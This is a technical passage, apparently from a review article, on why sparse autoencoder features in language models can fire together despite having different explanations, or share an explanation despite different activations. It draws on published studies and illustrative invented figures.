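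They then tested in two ways whether the lobes also sit apart in direction:

- They clustered the same features a second time, by decoder cosine, and measured how much the two sets of clusters had in common. Their measure, adjusted mutual information, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical clusters. As a control, they shuffled the labels of the direction-based clusters.
- They trained a simple classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its decoder direction, using 80% of the features, and tested it on the other 20%. As a control, they replaced the decoder directions with random ones.

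The real data scored 954 standard deviations above the shuffled labels and 74 above the random directions, so chance is not a serious explanation. These numbers measure how certain the link is, not how strong it is. With thousands of features, even a modest link can lie dozens of standard deviations from chance.

Li and colleagues tried five co-firing measures. Phi matched direction most closely on both tests, though the lobe for code and mathematics appeared with all five. They don't explain why phi did best, but base rates may be part of the reason. Simple matching and the overlap coefficient depend so heavily on base rates that clusters built on either will partly sort features by how often they fire. This is less of a problem with phi.

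Lobes are also very coarse. If two lobes are the same size, knowing a feature's lobe narrows 16,000 candidates to 8,000. Features for "drink", "coffee" and "tax law" would probably all fall in the English lobe, and the classifier could place all three correctly even if their directions held no information about which two fire together.

In a smaller analysis in the paper's appendix, Li and colleagues took each feature's nearest neighbours by decoder cosine and computed phi between the feature and each neighbour. Closer neighbours had higher phi, and the effect was stronger at layer 12 than at layer 0. This supports inferring joint firing from similar directions, but not the reverse, because the analysis started from features with similar directions and so excluded any pair that fired together but had very different directions.

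### The text around a feature's activations

*From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles, 2026) found almost no agreement between grouping features by the text in which they fire strongly and grouping them by decoder direction. The researchers studied 2,048 features of a GPT-2 Small SAE. For each feature, they drew a graph whose nodes were the 30 tokens most frequent near strong activations, and they linked two tokens if these appeared together at least three times. They then sorted the features into ten clusters by how similar their graphs were in structure, and compared these with ten clusters based on decoder cosine. The adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical clusters, was 0.002.

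To see whether the graphs captured something real, they labelled each feature by its typical tokens, such as symbols or letters, and calculated purity, the share of features whose label matches the most common label in their cluster:

| Basis for clustering | Overall purity | Purity of clusters dominated by letters |
|---|---|---|
| Graph structure | 0.760 | 0.516 |
| Decoder cosine | 0.754 | 0.000 |
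| Counts of typical tokens | 0.854 | 0.749 |

The zero means that decoder cosine produced no cluster in which letters were the most common label. Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues treat this as their main result, but it depends on one graph-based cluster of 161 features, about 83 of which had the label. The overall figures are even less impressive, because about three quarters of the features had the "symbol" label, and putting all 2,048 into a single cluster would give a purity of about 0.754. The graphs improve on that by roughly a dozen features, and counting tokens does far better than either method.

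The result also doesn't contradict that of Li and colleagues, because the graph comparison measures how often tokens occur and how they connect, regardless of which tokens they are. A feature for coffee and a feature for tax law could have nearly identical graphs without ever firing in the same passage. Decoder directions seem to miss some regularities in the contexts where features fire, but the study did not test whether they miss co-firing, and it used only about 79,000 tokens of text generated from templates.

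### Active features and human judgements of meaning

Activation records can be pictured as a table with a row for each token and a column for each feature. Functional similarity compares two columns. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, compared rows instead, computing the Jaccard similarity between the set of features active on one word and the set active on another. This let them use human judgements of meaning in place of machine-written explanations.

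The judgements came from psychology experiments in which people rated how typical things are of a category. Most people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. If active features follow human meaning, the features active on "bird" should overlap more with those on "robin" than with those on "penguin". In Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model, the rank correlation between overlap and typicality was around zero within most categories. Feature overlap did separate categories to some extent, but no better than the model's raw activations did.

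The raw activations also fail on typicality, so the SAE may just be reproducing a difference between the model and people. But a second experiment by Bolik and colleagues points to a complication in the activation records themselves. They put adjectives in front of nouns, as in "yellow shovel", and checked which of the noun's features stayed active. Typically 20 to 60% of them switched off, even though a yellow shovel is still a shovel, and the losses grew with each added adjective. In the middle layers, roughly 60% of the lost features had been active at an earlier layer. Most of these now had values close to zero on the noun before the activation function, and few were strongly negative.

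Two features that fire together on "shovel" may not fire together on "yellow shovel", so a measure of functional similarity that counts the tokens on which both fire will depend on phrasing that hardly changes the meaning. Counting over a wider window should reduce this problem, because a feature that doesn't fire on one token can still fire on another in the same passage.

### Why agreement with direction is not enough

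Song and colleagues link meaning to direction, and Li and colleagues link direction to co-firing. It is tempting to conclude that meaning must therefore go with co-firing, but correlation doesn't carry over in this way. If meaning has a correlation of r₁ with direction, and co-firing has a correlation of r₂ with direction, the correlation between meaning and co-firing can be as low as

r₁r₂ − √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

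If r₁ and r₂ are both 0.7, the correlation between meaning and co-firing could be as low as −0.02, so the two could be unrelated. The lower limit rises to 0.62 when both are 0.9. Neither study reports correlations of this kind, so the formula can only be used to work out how strong r₁ and r₂ would have to be to guarantee that meaning and co-firing are related.

The two studies also looked at different kinds of pairs. Song and colleagues compared features from separate SAEs, matched because they might be the same feature learned twice. Co-firing is measured between features of one SAE, such as "drink" and "coffee", which are not the same feature, so a test on near-duplicates provides little evidence about them.

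Comparing explanations directly with activating inputs has a different weakness, because the explanations come from those inputs. For example, the labelling method of Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, captions the images that activate a neuron most strongly and has GPT-3.5 summarise the captions into five candidate labels. Two neurons with the same top images will tend to get the same label, even if they respond differently to other images. Bai and colleagues partly guard against this by generating ten new images for each candidate label and checking how strongly the neuron responds to them. However, the score they use to choose a label also rewards new images that resemble the original top ones.

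The same applies to language models. If two features fire most strongly on the same tokens, the explainer will receive much the same excerpts with the same words marked, and its explanations will almost certainly be similar. When the features fire on different words in the same passages, the excerpts may overlap, but the marked words will differ, so the explanations should differ too. Agreement between meaning and co-firing should therefore be stronger when researchers count co-firing by token than by passage.

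Mercorio and colleagues do compare meaning with co-firing, by scoring each feature's neighbourhood. But none of the studies above counts the pairs that often fire together but whose explanations are far apart in meaning, and that number can't be worked out from the averages they report. A 16,000-feature SAE has 128 million pairs of features. If only one in 10,000 were of this kind, there would be nearly 13,000 of them, but a sample of 100 pairs would probably contain none.

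## Features that fire together but have different explanations

Two features with different explanations can fire together for three reasons. The things they respond to may occur together in text, as "drink" and "coffee" do. One explanation may be wrong, or the explainer may have described the same thing in two ways. Or the joint firing may be an artefact that disappears when researchers count more carefully. Only a faulty explanation needs rewriting, so it is worth finding the reason before marking an explanation down.

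### Words that go together and words that can replace each other

In "She drinks coffee every morning", the words "drinks" and "coffee" have a syntagmatic relation, because they occur together in the sentence. "Coffee" and "tea" have a paradigmatic relation, because either word could fill the same place. The distinction goes back to the Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure. A verb and its object usually have only the syntagmatic relation, since replacing "drinks" with "coffee" would make the sentence ungrammatical.

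Researchers who study word meaning also distinguish similarity from relatedness, or association. Hill, Reichart and Korhonen (2014) built *SimLex-999*, a test of 999 word pairs, around this distinction. They told their 500 raters that "cup" and "mug" are similar, whereas "car" and "tyre" are merely related because they are entirely different types of thing. Raters for an older, widely used test that left this distinction unclear gave "coffee" and "cup" 6.8 out of 10, higher than "car" and "train".

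Association and similarity usually go together. Hill and colleagues took word pairs from an experiment in which people wrote down the first word that a cue brought to mind. How often people gave each response had a rank correlation of 0.65 with how close the two words are in WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings. But more than 10% of the associated pairs, including "refrigerator" and "food", scored below 0.25 for similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. Similar words with little association are harder to find, and their example is "camel" and "dromedary". Since co-firing mostly follows association, some pairs of features will fire together and differ in meaning even if every explanation is perfect.

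The distinction between similarity and relatedness also affects how researchers compare explanations. If an embedding model places related words close together, "coffee" and "cup" will have a high cosine similarity and won't count as a mismatch. Researchers can ask a language-model judge to rate similarity and disregard mere relatedness, much as Hill and colleagues asked their raters to do. Even then, a verb and a noun are awkward to compare. Hill and colleagues left out pairs from different parts of speech, such as "run" and "marathon", because they thought people would find them very difficult to rate. If a judge gives the explanations of "drink" and "coffee" a 2 out of 10, the rating may reflect little more than the difference between an action and a substance.

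### Comparing co-firing profiles

Phi and Jaccard measure direct co-firing, so they favour features for words that appear together. To find features for words that can replace each other, researchers can compare the features' profiles, which list how often each feature fires with each of the others. "Coffee" and "tea" may seldom appear in the same passage, but both appear with words like "cup" and "brewing".

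Suppose the 10,000 invented passages used earlier also include 120 with an active "tea" feature, 20 of which are coffee passages too. The Jaccard similarity of "coffee" and "tea" is 20/250, or 0.08, far below the 0.35 of "coffee" and "drink". Now count how many passages each of the three shares with four other features:

| | "Cup" | "Brewing" | "Thirst" | "Glass" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Coffee" | 60 | 40 | 5 | 5 |
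| "Tea" | 50 | 45 | 5 | 5 |
| "Drink" | 40 | 5 | 50 | 60 |

The cosine between the rows for "coffee" and "tea" is 0.99, and between "coffee" and "drink" it is 0.49. "Tea" is therefore closer to "coffee" by profile, although "drink" is closer by direct co-firing. A real profile would have thousands of entries, and researchers would probably use phi or PMI values to keep very common features from dominating.

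Profiles capture similarity only partly. Hill and colleagues tested the word-vector models of the time, which also compare words by the contexts they appear in, and found that every model captured association better than similarity. Models trained on grammatical relations did better than those trained on running text. Hill and colleagues found no evidence that a narrower context window also helped, though earlier studies had suggested it would.

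The results are from 2014 and concern words, so they are only a guide to what might happen with features. They suggest that a profile counted over 256-token chunks will mostly reflect topic, which would make the profiles of "coffee" and "drink" much more similar than they are in the table. A profile of the features that fire on the verb governing each mention of coffee should work better, because "tea" would share many of those verbs and "drink", being a verb itself, would share few.

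*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a measured case similar to "drink" and "coffee". The researchers gave Gemma 2 2B short prompts that ended in phrases such as "The capital city of China is", and linked features in neighbouring layers whose activations had a correlation above 0.9 across the prompt's tokens. This produced separate groups of features, including one for China and one for capital cities. Both groups are active in the same prompt, so counting by prompt would pair them, but the token-by-token correlation kept them apart. The researchers wrote the prompts to contain a country and a relation, so the result doesn't indicate how often such pairs arise in ordinary text.

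### Shared topics and kinds of document

Two features can also fire in the same passages without any grammatical link, because one kind of document contains what both respond to. A feature for "plaintiff" and a feature for citations of statutes would be a typical pair. The word and the citations rarely stand in a fixed grammatical relation, and neither could replace the other, but court opinions contain many of both. This kind of co-occurrence separates the lobe for code and mathematics that Li and colleagues found from the lobe for English prose.

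Researchers can test for this by measuring the correlation again within the topic. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 passages come from court opinions. The "plaintiff" feature is active in 500 of them, the citation feature in 400 and both in 200, and neither is active anywhere else. Over the whole corpus, phi is 0.42. Within the court opinions it is 0, because the "plaintiff" feature is active in half of the passages overall and in half of those where the citation feature is active. The shared topic therefore accounts for the whole correlation.

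If all 260 passages in which "drink" or "coffee" fires are among 500 passages about food and drink, phi within those 500 is 0.27. That is lower than the 0.51 for the whole corpus but well above zero, so the topic explains only part of the relation between the two features.

The researcher has to choose the passages by something other than whether the two features fire, such as where the text came from. Keeping only the 260 passages in which "drink" or "coffee" fires would give a phi of −0.47. That set excludes every passage where neither feature fires, so when one doesn't fire, the other must.

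High co-occurrence also makes features harder to learn. According to *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025), it often arises when the data contain a mixture of concepts or when one concept is highly correlated with another. The SAE training algorithm the paper proposes recovers every feature only if co-occurrence stays below a critical threshold. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), like Peng and colleagues, points out that training can't reliably separate two concepts that always occur together.

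Two concepts that almost always occur together are likely to end up as one feature, whose explanation may mention only one of them. If every web page in a corpus ended with a copyright sign and "all rights reserved", a single feature could stand for the whole footer. For the same reason, two features of the same SAE that fire on nearly all the same tokens are unlikely to stand for unrelated concepts. If their explanations are unrelated, the explanations are the first thing to doubt.

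### Several features on one token

Features can fire on the same token because each captures part of what is going on there. Clarke and colleagues looked for groups of such features by linking those that often fire on the same token, with Jaccard similarity as the link strength. They then deleted weak links until no connected group had more than 200 features.

One group of features in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b fires on the word "of" in phrases about amounts. One feature, called the hub, fires in every case. The others, called spokes, fire for particular amounts, such as "some of" or "all of". The hub's explanation might be "the word 'of'", which has little in common with an explanation about partial or complete quantities, but all of these explanations could be right.

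The spokes also fire together. Both the "some of" and "all of" features are active in phrases such as "many of", where the "some of" feature is stronger, and "almost all of", where the "all of" feature is stronger. The two features would have nearly opposite explanations, but it makes sense that they fire together because these phrases describe amounts between "some" and "all". Clarke and colleagues point out that the pattern can be predicted from the two features' separate meanings, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to explain features one at a time.

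Ambiguous words seem to have a similar effect. In layer 8 of GPT-2 small, Clarke and colleagues found five features that respond to different uses of "how", such as asking a question ("How did you guys meet?") and expressing degree ("how difficult this issue is"). Clear cases mostly activate the features for one use. A phrase such as "how I train you", which could begin a question or be part of a statement, splits the activation between several features. They suggest that this split may represent the model's uncertainty about which reading is right. The pattern would also appear if the SAE had only a few features for "how" and rebuilt every intermediate use from a mixture of them.

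Groups of features that fire together become smaller and less common in wider SAEs. Clarke and colleagues compared SAEs with 768 to 49,152 features on the same layer of GPT-2 small, and found that the rate at which features fire together on a token fell with each increase in width. Some of this drop is automatic, because the number of features active on a token levels off at about 30 as the SAE gets wider, so any particular pair is less likely to fire together. But pairs that fired together more often than they would if they were independent also became less common.

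Clarke and colleagues suggest that a small SAE might have one feature for "red" and another for "circle", while a large one has room for a "red circle" feature. If so, a mismatch between "red" and "circle" reflects the size of the SAE as much as the model. Sparsity also seems to matter. In an SAE of the same width where about 22 features fire per token instead of about 80, they found a similar "of" group whose features divided the amounts more cleanly. Groups that come from ambiguity might not shrink in the same way, because a wider SAE could have more features for a word's possible readings, and several of them might need to be active at once.

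These examples come from a manual search through groups that looked interpretable, so we can't tell from them how common such combinations are. Clarke and colleagues also found that the groups in Gemma-2-2b were generally less interpretable than those in GPT-2 small.

### Features built from earlier features

A feature may depend on several features in the previous layer, and it will then fire together with all of them. Balcells and colleagues used necessity and sufficiency, the two conditional frequencies described earlier, to search GPT-2 small for features with exactly two strong partners in the previous layer.

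One example is a feature in layer 2 for mentions of Estonia. Two features in layer 1 have a necessity of at least 0.999 for it, so each is active on at least 99.9% of the tokens where the Estonia feature fires, and both are active on at least 99.8%. One has the explanation "locations and countries in the Baltic region". The other's explanation covers place names, especially Estonia, and "individuals related to legal matters". The combination is plausible because the second feature would be ambiguous by itself, and the Baltic feature could show whether Estonia or a person in a legal case is meant. A lamb feature in layer 2 has a similar pair, one for sheep and one for the word "Lamb" next to certain suffixes.

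Balcells and colleagues describe these patterns as resembling AND gates. Necessity means that both partners fire whenever the Estonia feature does, but in a true AND, the Estonia feature would also fire whenever both partners do. Suppose the two partners are active together on 1,000 tokens, and the Estonia feature fires on only 100 of them and on no other tokens. Both necessities would be 1, although the Estonia feature is inactive on 90% of the tokens where an AND gate would be on. Checking for an AND therefore also requires measuring P(Estonia given both partners).

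The OR patterns have the same gap. Balcells and colleagues found them using sufficiency, which means that the later feature fires whenever either partner does, but it may also fire at other times. For example, a layer-1 feature for the term "Life" has partners in layer 0 with explanations about organisations with "Life" in their names and about "MetLife Stadium" and "Half-Life".

Those two partners probably differ in the spelling they respond to. The layer-0 SAE reads the model's activations before the first layer has processed them, when they contain only the current token and its position, so no feature there can distinguish the "Life" in an insurer's name from the "Life" in a video game's. But GPT-2 has separate tokens for "Life" with and without a space in front, and "MetLife" and "Half-Life" both contain the version without one. If this is right, the two layer-0 features respond to different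 versions of the token, the layer-1 feature responds to both, and the explainer described a difference in spacing as a difference in subject matter.

Balcells and colleagues also traced features that become more specific from layer to layer. A feature in layer 2 responds to "evidence" in court cases, economics and science, and a related one in layer 4 responds mainly to evidence in court. Such pairs have overlapping explanations, so the mismatch is mild, but it can look large in the statistics. Necessity is high because the specific feature nearly always fires with the general one, but Jaccard is low because the general one often fires alone.

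All these links are correlations. Balcells and colleagues removed earlier features to see what changed, and found that the links often, but not always, correspond to causal ones.

### Wrong explanations

So far the explanations have mostly been right. Balcells and colleagues also found pairs whose activations were almost identical but whose explanations differed because one was wrong. They came across these by looking for features in neighbouring layers with a high Pearson correlation and dissimilar explanations, then reading the tokens that activated them most strongly. They print three examples:

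| Explanation of the earlier feature | What it responds to | Explanation of the later feature | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "words related to padding or cushioning" | "pad" and "pads" | objects with flat surfaces, used for writing, gaming or medicine | 0.991 |
| a geographical location, possibly a country or region | "ria" | the term "ria" | 0.992 |
| "names followed by a country or position" | "aur" | the word "aur" | 0.998 |

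In each case GPT-3.5 described a meaning when the feature was really responding to a string of letters. Both explanations of the "pad" features are wrong in this way, since writing pads, gaming pads and medical pads are all called "pad". An embedding model would place cushioning some distance from flat surfaces, although both descriptions come from the same three letters. As with "Life", the first "pad" feature is in layer 0, where no feature can distinguish cushioning from a notepad.

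A correlation above 0.99 between features in neighbouring layers with different explanations is strong evidence that an explanation is faulty, because features that are merely related rarely match so closely. Balcells and colleagues had a person judge the explanations of random pairs at different correlations, and settled on about 0.95 as the point at which two features stop being equivalent. The evidence is weaker at lower correlations. Of the ten random pairs they print with correlations between 0.5 and 1, four have explanations with no obvious connection, such as technical jargon and musical instruments at 0.76, or the surname "Mul" and the city of Varanasi at 0.71. Ten pairs are too few to estimate a rate, and some of the four may reflect real relations, but they suggest that bad explanations were not unusual in this set.

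More recent explainers make such errors too. Deng and colleagues used explanations from GPT-4o mini and report that these were often unreliable. Prompts about Spain activated groups of features whose explanations never mentioned Spain. Some groups for the word "beautiful" included features about Scotland, and some groups for languages such as French had explanations about programming.

Deng and colleagues take this as a sign that some SAE features respond to several unrelated things, but the explanation could equally be wrong. "Language" can mean French or Python, so an explainer given the wrong excerpts might describe a consistent feature as being about code. Only the activations can show which is the case. The code explanation is incomplete if the feature fires on both French and Python, and wrong if it never fires on Python.

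Liu and Deng read tokens off a feature's encoder direction without using an explainer, and researchers can also check an explanation against those tokens. For the "pad" feature, the tokens should include "pad" and "pads" and have little to do with cushioning. The check should work best for features that depend on a particular token and for features in early layers, where the activations are still close to the tokens. It would be much less useful for a feature that responds to court evidence but not to other evidence, because that distinction depends on the surrounding text.

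### Explanations that are right but uneven

The "panic" feature described earlier has similar statistics, but none of its explanations is badly wrong. "Phrases related to feelings of intense fear or alarm" and "instances of the word 'panic'" both fit text about panic but differ in breadth. Correcting one of them would not help much, so it would be better to give the explainer both sets of excerpts at once or to use one explanation for both features.

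Researchers can check whether one explanation is wrong or both describe the same thing by swapping the explanations and scoring each on the other feature. If "the word 'panic'" and "intense fear or alarm" each predict the activations of both features about equally well, they describe the same thing. If "padding or cushioning" does poorly on both features and "the word 'pad'" does well on both, "padding or cushioning" is wrong.

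The hardest cases are explanations that fit a feature's strongest activations but miss its role. In layer 0 of GPT-2 small, Clarke and colleagues found a group of eight features for the days of the week, with a hub and one spoke for each day. The hub activates most strongly on "Tuesday", so on its own it looks like a second Tuesday feature. But it also fires on the other days when no space precedes the word. For "Friday" without a space, the Friday feature and the hub are about equally active.

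A feature explained as "Tuesday" and a feature explained as "Friday" fire on the same token, which looks like a contradiction. The hub's explanation would do well on the top excerpts and fail only on excerpts drawn from the full range of activations. Clarke and colleagues found similar hubs for British and American spelling, for words ending in "ist" and "ism", and for singular and plural nationalities such as "German" and "Germans".

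### Artefacts of counting

Some features appear to fire together because of how activations are counted, regardless of what either feature means. A common cause is counting the marker that opens every text. Suppose one feature fires on this marker in all of 1,000 documents and on 500 other tokens, and a second feature fires on the same 1,000 markers and on 300 tokens where the first does not fire. Their Jaccard similarity by token is 1,000/1,800, or 0.56, but it is 0 if the markers are excluded.

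The effect can also distort results for other features. When Clarke and colleagues first included the marker in their counts for Gemma-2-2b, their procedure needed a very high cut-off to break the features into groups of the intended size, and real but weaker relations would have fallen below it. They then excluded the marker, as Deng and colleagues also do.

Jaccard similarity corrects for pairing a very common feature with a rare one, but not for pairing two very common features. If two independent features are each active in 95% of passages, their Jaccard similarity is 0.90, although their phi is 0. A ranking by Jaccard would place them among each other's closest neighbours even if their explanations were unrelated. Deng and colleagues avoid this problem by discarding every feature that fires on more than 1% of tokens, the same limit that Neuronpedia, a public database of SAE features,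 uses to define sparse features. This also discards any common feature with a real role, possibly including hubs such as the one for "of".

With a low activation threshold, two features can overlap heavily on weak activations without sharing any strong ones. Suppose each feature fires strongly on 100 tokens of different words and weakly on the same 400 commas. Their Jaccard similarity is 400/600, or 0.67, with a threshold of zero, and 0 with a threshold that excludes the commas. The weak activations may still play a role in the model's computation, but the explanations don't describe them, so a mismatch based on them is not evidence that an explanation is wrong.

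Very small samples can also produce strong correlations. Deng and colleagues' prompts for capitals are about 30 tokens long. If two features are each active on only one token in such a prompt, and it happens to be the same token, their correlation is exactly 1. Deng and colleagues had better evidence for their main groups because they compared results across prompts. The main group for China was identical in the capital and currency prompts.

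### Finding the cause for a particular pair

It is best to look for artefacts first, because a relation that doesn't exist needs no explanation, and to check the explanations before interpreting the relation. For two features of the same SAE, the steps are:

1. Count the joint firings again on text that played no part in finding the pair. Leave out special tokens and repeat the count with a higher activation threshold. Ten joint firings is a reasonable minimum, so a pair that fires together once in a million tokens needs about ten million. Compare the count with what the two base rates would produce by chance. If little remains, the relation was an artefact.
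2. Score each explanation on its own feature, using excerpts from the full range of activation strengths, and read some of the excerpts. If a feature has a near-copy in the next layer, with a correlation above about 0.95, compare their explanations too. Rewrite any explanation that fails, then see whether the mismatch is still there.
3. Score each explanation on the other feature. If both do about as well there as on their own, the features respond to the same thing and the explanations differ only in wording.
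4. If both explanations hold up and fit only their own features, count the joint firings by token. Features that share many tokens are probably working in combination, or one is more general than the other. The two conditional frequencies help to separate these cases: if one is close to 1 and the other is low, the feature that fires alone more often is the more general one or a hub.
5. If the features share passages but few tokens, compute phi again within a single topic. A phi near zero points to a shared topic or kind of document. If a clear relation remains, read the passages to see whether the words stand in a regular grammatical relation, such as verb and object.

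The cosine between the decoder directions can support step 3. If two features have nearly the same direction and nearly the same activations, they are almost certainly duplicates. Suvorikova and colleagues show with two constructions that neither similarity is enough on its own.

With the invented figures, the "drink" and "coffee" features pass the first three steps if their explanations are accurate. They both fire in 90 passages but never on the same token, and their phi within the food and drink passages is 0.27, so they are probably grammatical partners, and neither explanation needs to change.

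Other pairs may need more than one pass through the steps, because a mismatch can have several causes. The days-of-the-week hub and the Friday feature fail at step 2, because the hub's explanation, "Tuesday", doesn't fit its activations on other days. Rewriting that explanation as "a day of the week with no space before it" corrects the error, and the pair then reaches step 4. The explanations still differ there, but the difference is real, because one feature identifies the day and the other marks the missing space.

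## Features with the same explanation that behave differently

Two features can also have nearly the same explanation but different activation records. The explainer may have described two distinct features in the same broad words, in which case better explanations would differ. Or the SAE may have divided one concept among several features that fire in different places, in which case the explanations can be accurate and the mismatch comes from the features the SAE learned.

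### Five coffee features in one layer

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from 2024, using an SAE with 32,768 features for each of its 32 layers. On Neuronpedia, the explanations of more than 150 of these features mention coffee. Five of those features are in layer 18, so they come from the same SAE and could fire on the same tokens.

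For each of the five, the researchers chose ten words or phrases that ought to activate it strongly if its explanation was right. The list for cafés and coffee culture included "Barista" and "Coffeehouse playlist", while the list for wine and coffee included "Merlot" and "Flat white". They ran every list through the model, rescaled the activations so that features with large values would not dominate, and added them up:

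| Explanation of the feature | Drinks list | General coffee list | Experiences list | Cafés list | Culture list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drinks, particularly wine and coffee | 0.48 | 0 | 1.12 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Coffee and related terms | 1.89 | 2.02 | 1.45 | 2.50 | 4.16 |
| Coffee and coffee-related experiences | 3.38 | 1.81 | 0.86 | 2.43 | 2.68 |
| Cafés and coffee culture | 2.58 | 1.15 | 1.81 | 4.18 | 3.35 |
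| Coffee and its cultural significance | 0 | 1.69 | 0.33 | 0.96 | 1.09 |

If the explanations distinguished the features, each list would get its highest total from the feature it was written for. Only two lists did, the general coffee list and the cafés list, and random matching would produce one on average. Ronge and colleagues conclude that the explanations can't be used to tell these features apart.

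The test is small, and its lists overlap. Three of the ten terms on the culture list begin with "coffee", but only one on the general list does. The general coffee feature's total of 4.16 on the culture list is therefore about what we would expect from its explanation. The experiences feature's totals are harder to reconcile with its explanation, because they were lowest on its own list and highest on the list of drinks.

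Four of the five features also responded to most of the lists, so this is mainly a failure to distinguish overlapping features. Two features in layer 27 differ more sharply. Both explanations are about coffee and culture, and both features fire to a similar degree on "arabica", "robusta" and "roastery", but only one fires on "espresso", "latte" and "cappuccino".

The general coffee feature's explanation had done well in an earlier test. Ronge and colleagues wrote four groups of sentences, ranging from topics like theoretical physics to explicit mentions of coffee, and the feature's activation rose from each group to the next. An explanation can separate a feature from unrelated text but fail to distinguish it from the most similar features.

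### What the coffee explanations leave out

The following three features all have explanations that mention coffee, but none of the explanations indicates how much the feature depends on the surrounding words. The drinks feature fires mainly on tokens that follow "cup of" or "drank", including in "cup of poison", and does not fire on "coffee" alone. Its totals are so low partly because the test used isolated words and short phrases. A feature in layer 17 fires on "Africa" in "coffee from Africa" but not in "zebras from Africa". The general coffee feature fires on coffee words whatever surrounds them.

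Explanations also describe words, while features fire on tokens, which can be fragments of words. Every coffee feature that Ronge and colleagues found active on "cappuccino" fired only on the fragment "app". The coffee features fired on mostly the same fragments, so the fragments don't explain the differences between these features. But a researcher who checked only the last token of "cappuccino" would record all the features that fired on "app" as inactive.

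Some gaps have no obvious cause. Only five of the coffee features fire on "macchiato", and a layer-27 feature explained as "words related to coffee" fires on "frappuccino" and "arabica" but on none of the other terms tried. An explainer given only excerpts in which a feature fires cannot detect such exceptions.

The explanations also leave out how often a feature is active. One feature in layer 15 has an explanation about mentions of climate change, but it is active on 96.67% of tokens. If a second feature had the same explanation and fired only on actual mentions, the two would match in meaning but have a phi close to 0.

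Ronge and colleagues also found three features with the same explanation, "references to coffee", in layers 6, 19 and 29. They respond differently to the same passage about coffee. Each layer has its own SAE, and nothing in training makes features in different layers correspond, which makes the difference less surprising. The explanation of the layer-29 feature is also wrong, because the feature fires on the letters "coff", including in "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it, the model completed a sentence about a funeral with "casket" instead of "coffin". The explanations about cushioning for a feature that responds to "pad" are wrong in the same way.

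### Splitting and absorption

Two known effects of SAE training can produce features with similar explanations that hardly ever fire together.

In feature splitting, a broad feature in a small SAE corresponds to several narrower ones in a larger SAE. Ronge and colleagues cite an example from Templeton and colleagues, who found one feature for San Francisco in an SAE with 1 million features, two in an SAE with 4 million, and eleven in an SAE with 34 million.

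In feature absorption, a general feature does not fire on some specific cases because a more specific feature already represents the general concept there. For example, a coffee feature might fire on "latte" but not on "espresso", because the espresso feature already adds the coffee direction to the reconstruction. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, credit the idea of feature absorption to Chanin and colleagues.

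The table below uses invented activations to show both effects. The first three tokens come from a recipe and the last three from a café review. The second column shows a single coffee feature, the next two show the features that might replace it after splitting, and the last two show absorption.

| Token | Undivided coffee feature | Split: recipes | Split: cafés | Absorption: general coffee | Absorption: espresso |
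|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "coffee" (recipe) | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| "latte" (recipe) | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| "espresso" (recipe) | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| "coffee" (café) | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| "latte" (café) | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| "espresso" (café) | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 5 |

The two features in each pair never fire on the same token, so their Jaccard similarity is 0, but their explanations are likely to be similar. For the split pair, both sets of excerpts given to the explainer would have the same three words marked, and it would probably produce "coffee drinks" twice unless it picked up the difference in setting. For the absorption pair, the general feature would also get "coffee drinks", since nothing in its excerpts shows that espresso is missing. The other feature might get "espresso and similar coffee drinks".

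Counting over a wider window separates the two cases. If the recipe and the review each count as one passage, the split features still never activate in the same passage. The absorption pair now has a Jaccard similarity of 1, because each passage mentions both espresso and other coffee.

Absorption happens because merging directions that occur together lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose the word "espresso" is represented by 3 units of the coffee direction and 4 units of its own direction, at right angles to the first. Two separate features would have a total activation of 7. A merged feature has an activation of only 5, but the coffee feature then doesn't activate on "espresso".

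Splitting doesn't reduce the sparsity penalty in this way, since one feature still fires on each token with the same strength. But it doesn't increase the penalty either, and a large SAE has features to spare. In practice, the narrower features can also point in slightly different directions, so each fits its own contexts better than one shared direction would.

Real cases of absorption will be less tidy than the table, which assumes that the general feature is off wherever the specific one is active. Suvorikova and colleagues make the same assumption in their theory. Zhang and Wang point out that absorption is also compatible with one feature firing mostly where the other does, as would happen if the general coffee feature failed to fire on only some mentions of espresso.

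### Similar directions, separate firing

Zhang and Wang evaluated more than 600 SAEs and counted two features as redundant if the cosine between their decoder directions was at least 0.7. The features that account for the most activation were more redundant and, according to the paper's DAME scorer, harder to explain. In the median SAE, the quarter of features with the largest average share of total activation had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active feature.

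Some redundant features fire on the same tokens, but others have different encoder directions and fire in different places. Zhang and Wang call this feature sharding. Their main example is a pair of features from a TopK SAE with 65,536 features, trained on Pythia-160M. One fires on "the", and the other on possessives such as "whose" and "'s". Their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74, but their encoder directions have one of only 0.21. In 192 short texts, they fired 316 and 57 times but only 7 times together, a Jaccard similarity of 0.019.

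The two features fired together seven times, which is a small part of either feature's activity but more than chance would produce. The texts contained at most 24,576 tokens, and in a sample of that size, two independent features this common would fire together about once. The small overlap therefore doesn't mean that one feature is less likely to fire when the other does.

Zhang and Wang interpret sharding as a concept combined with an unrelated context. In their example, the SAE divides a direction for colour among several features. One might fire on colour near gendered language and another on colour in a certain grammatical role. Someone tracing how the model uses colour on one input would find whichever feature fits that input's context and could miss the rest.

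The colour case is hypothetical, and the measured pair only loosely fits the description of one concept in two unrelated settings. "The" and "whose" both introduce nouns, so the two features look more like two kinds within one grammatical category. The same goes for another of their pairs (decoder cosine 0.76), in which one feature fires on "they" and the other on "he" and "she". The explanation "third-person pronouns" would be correct for both, yet the features never fired together in a fresh sample of text.

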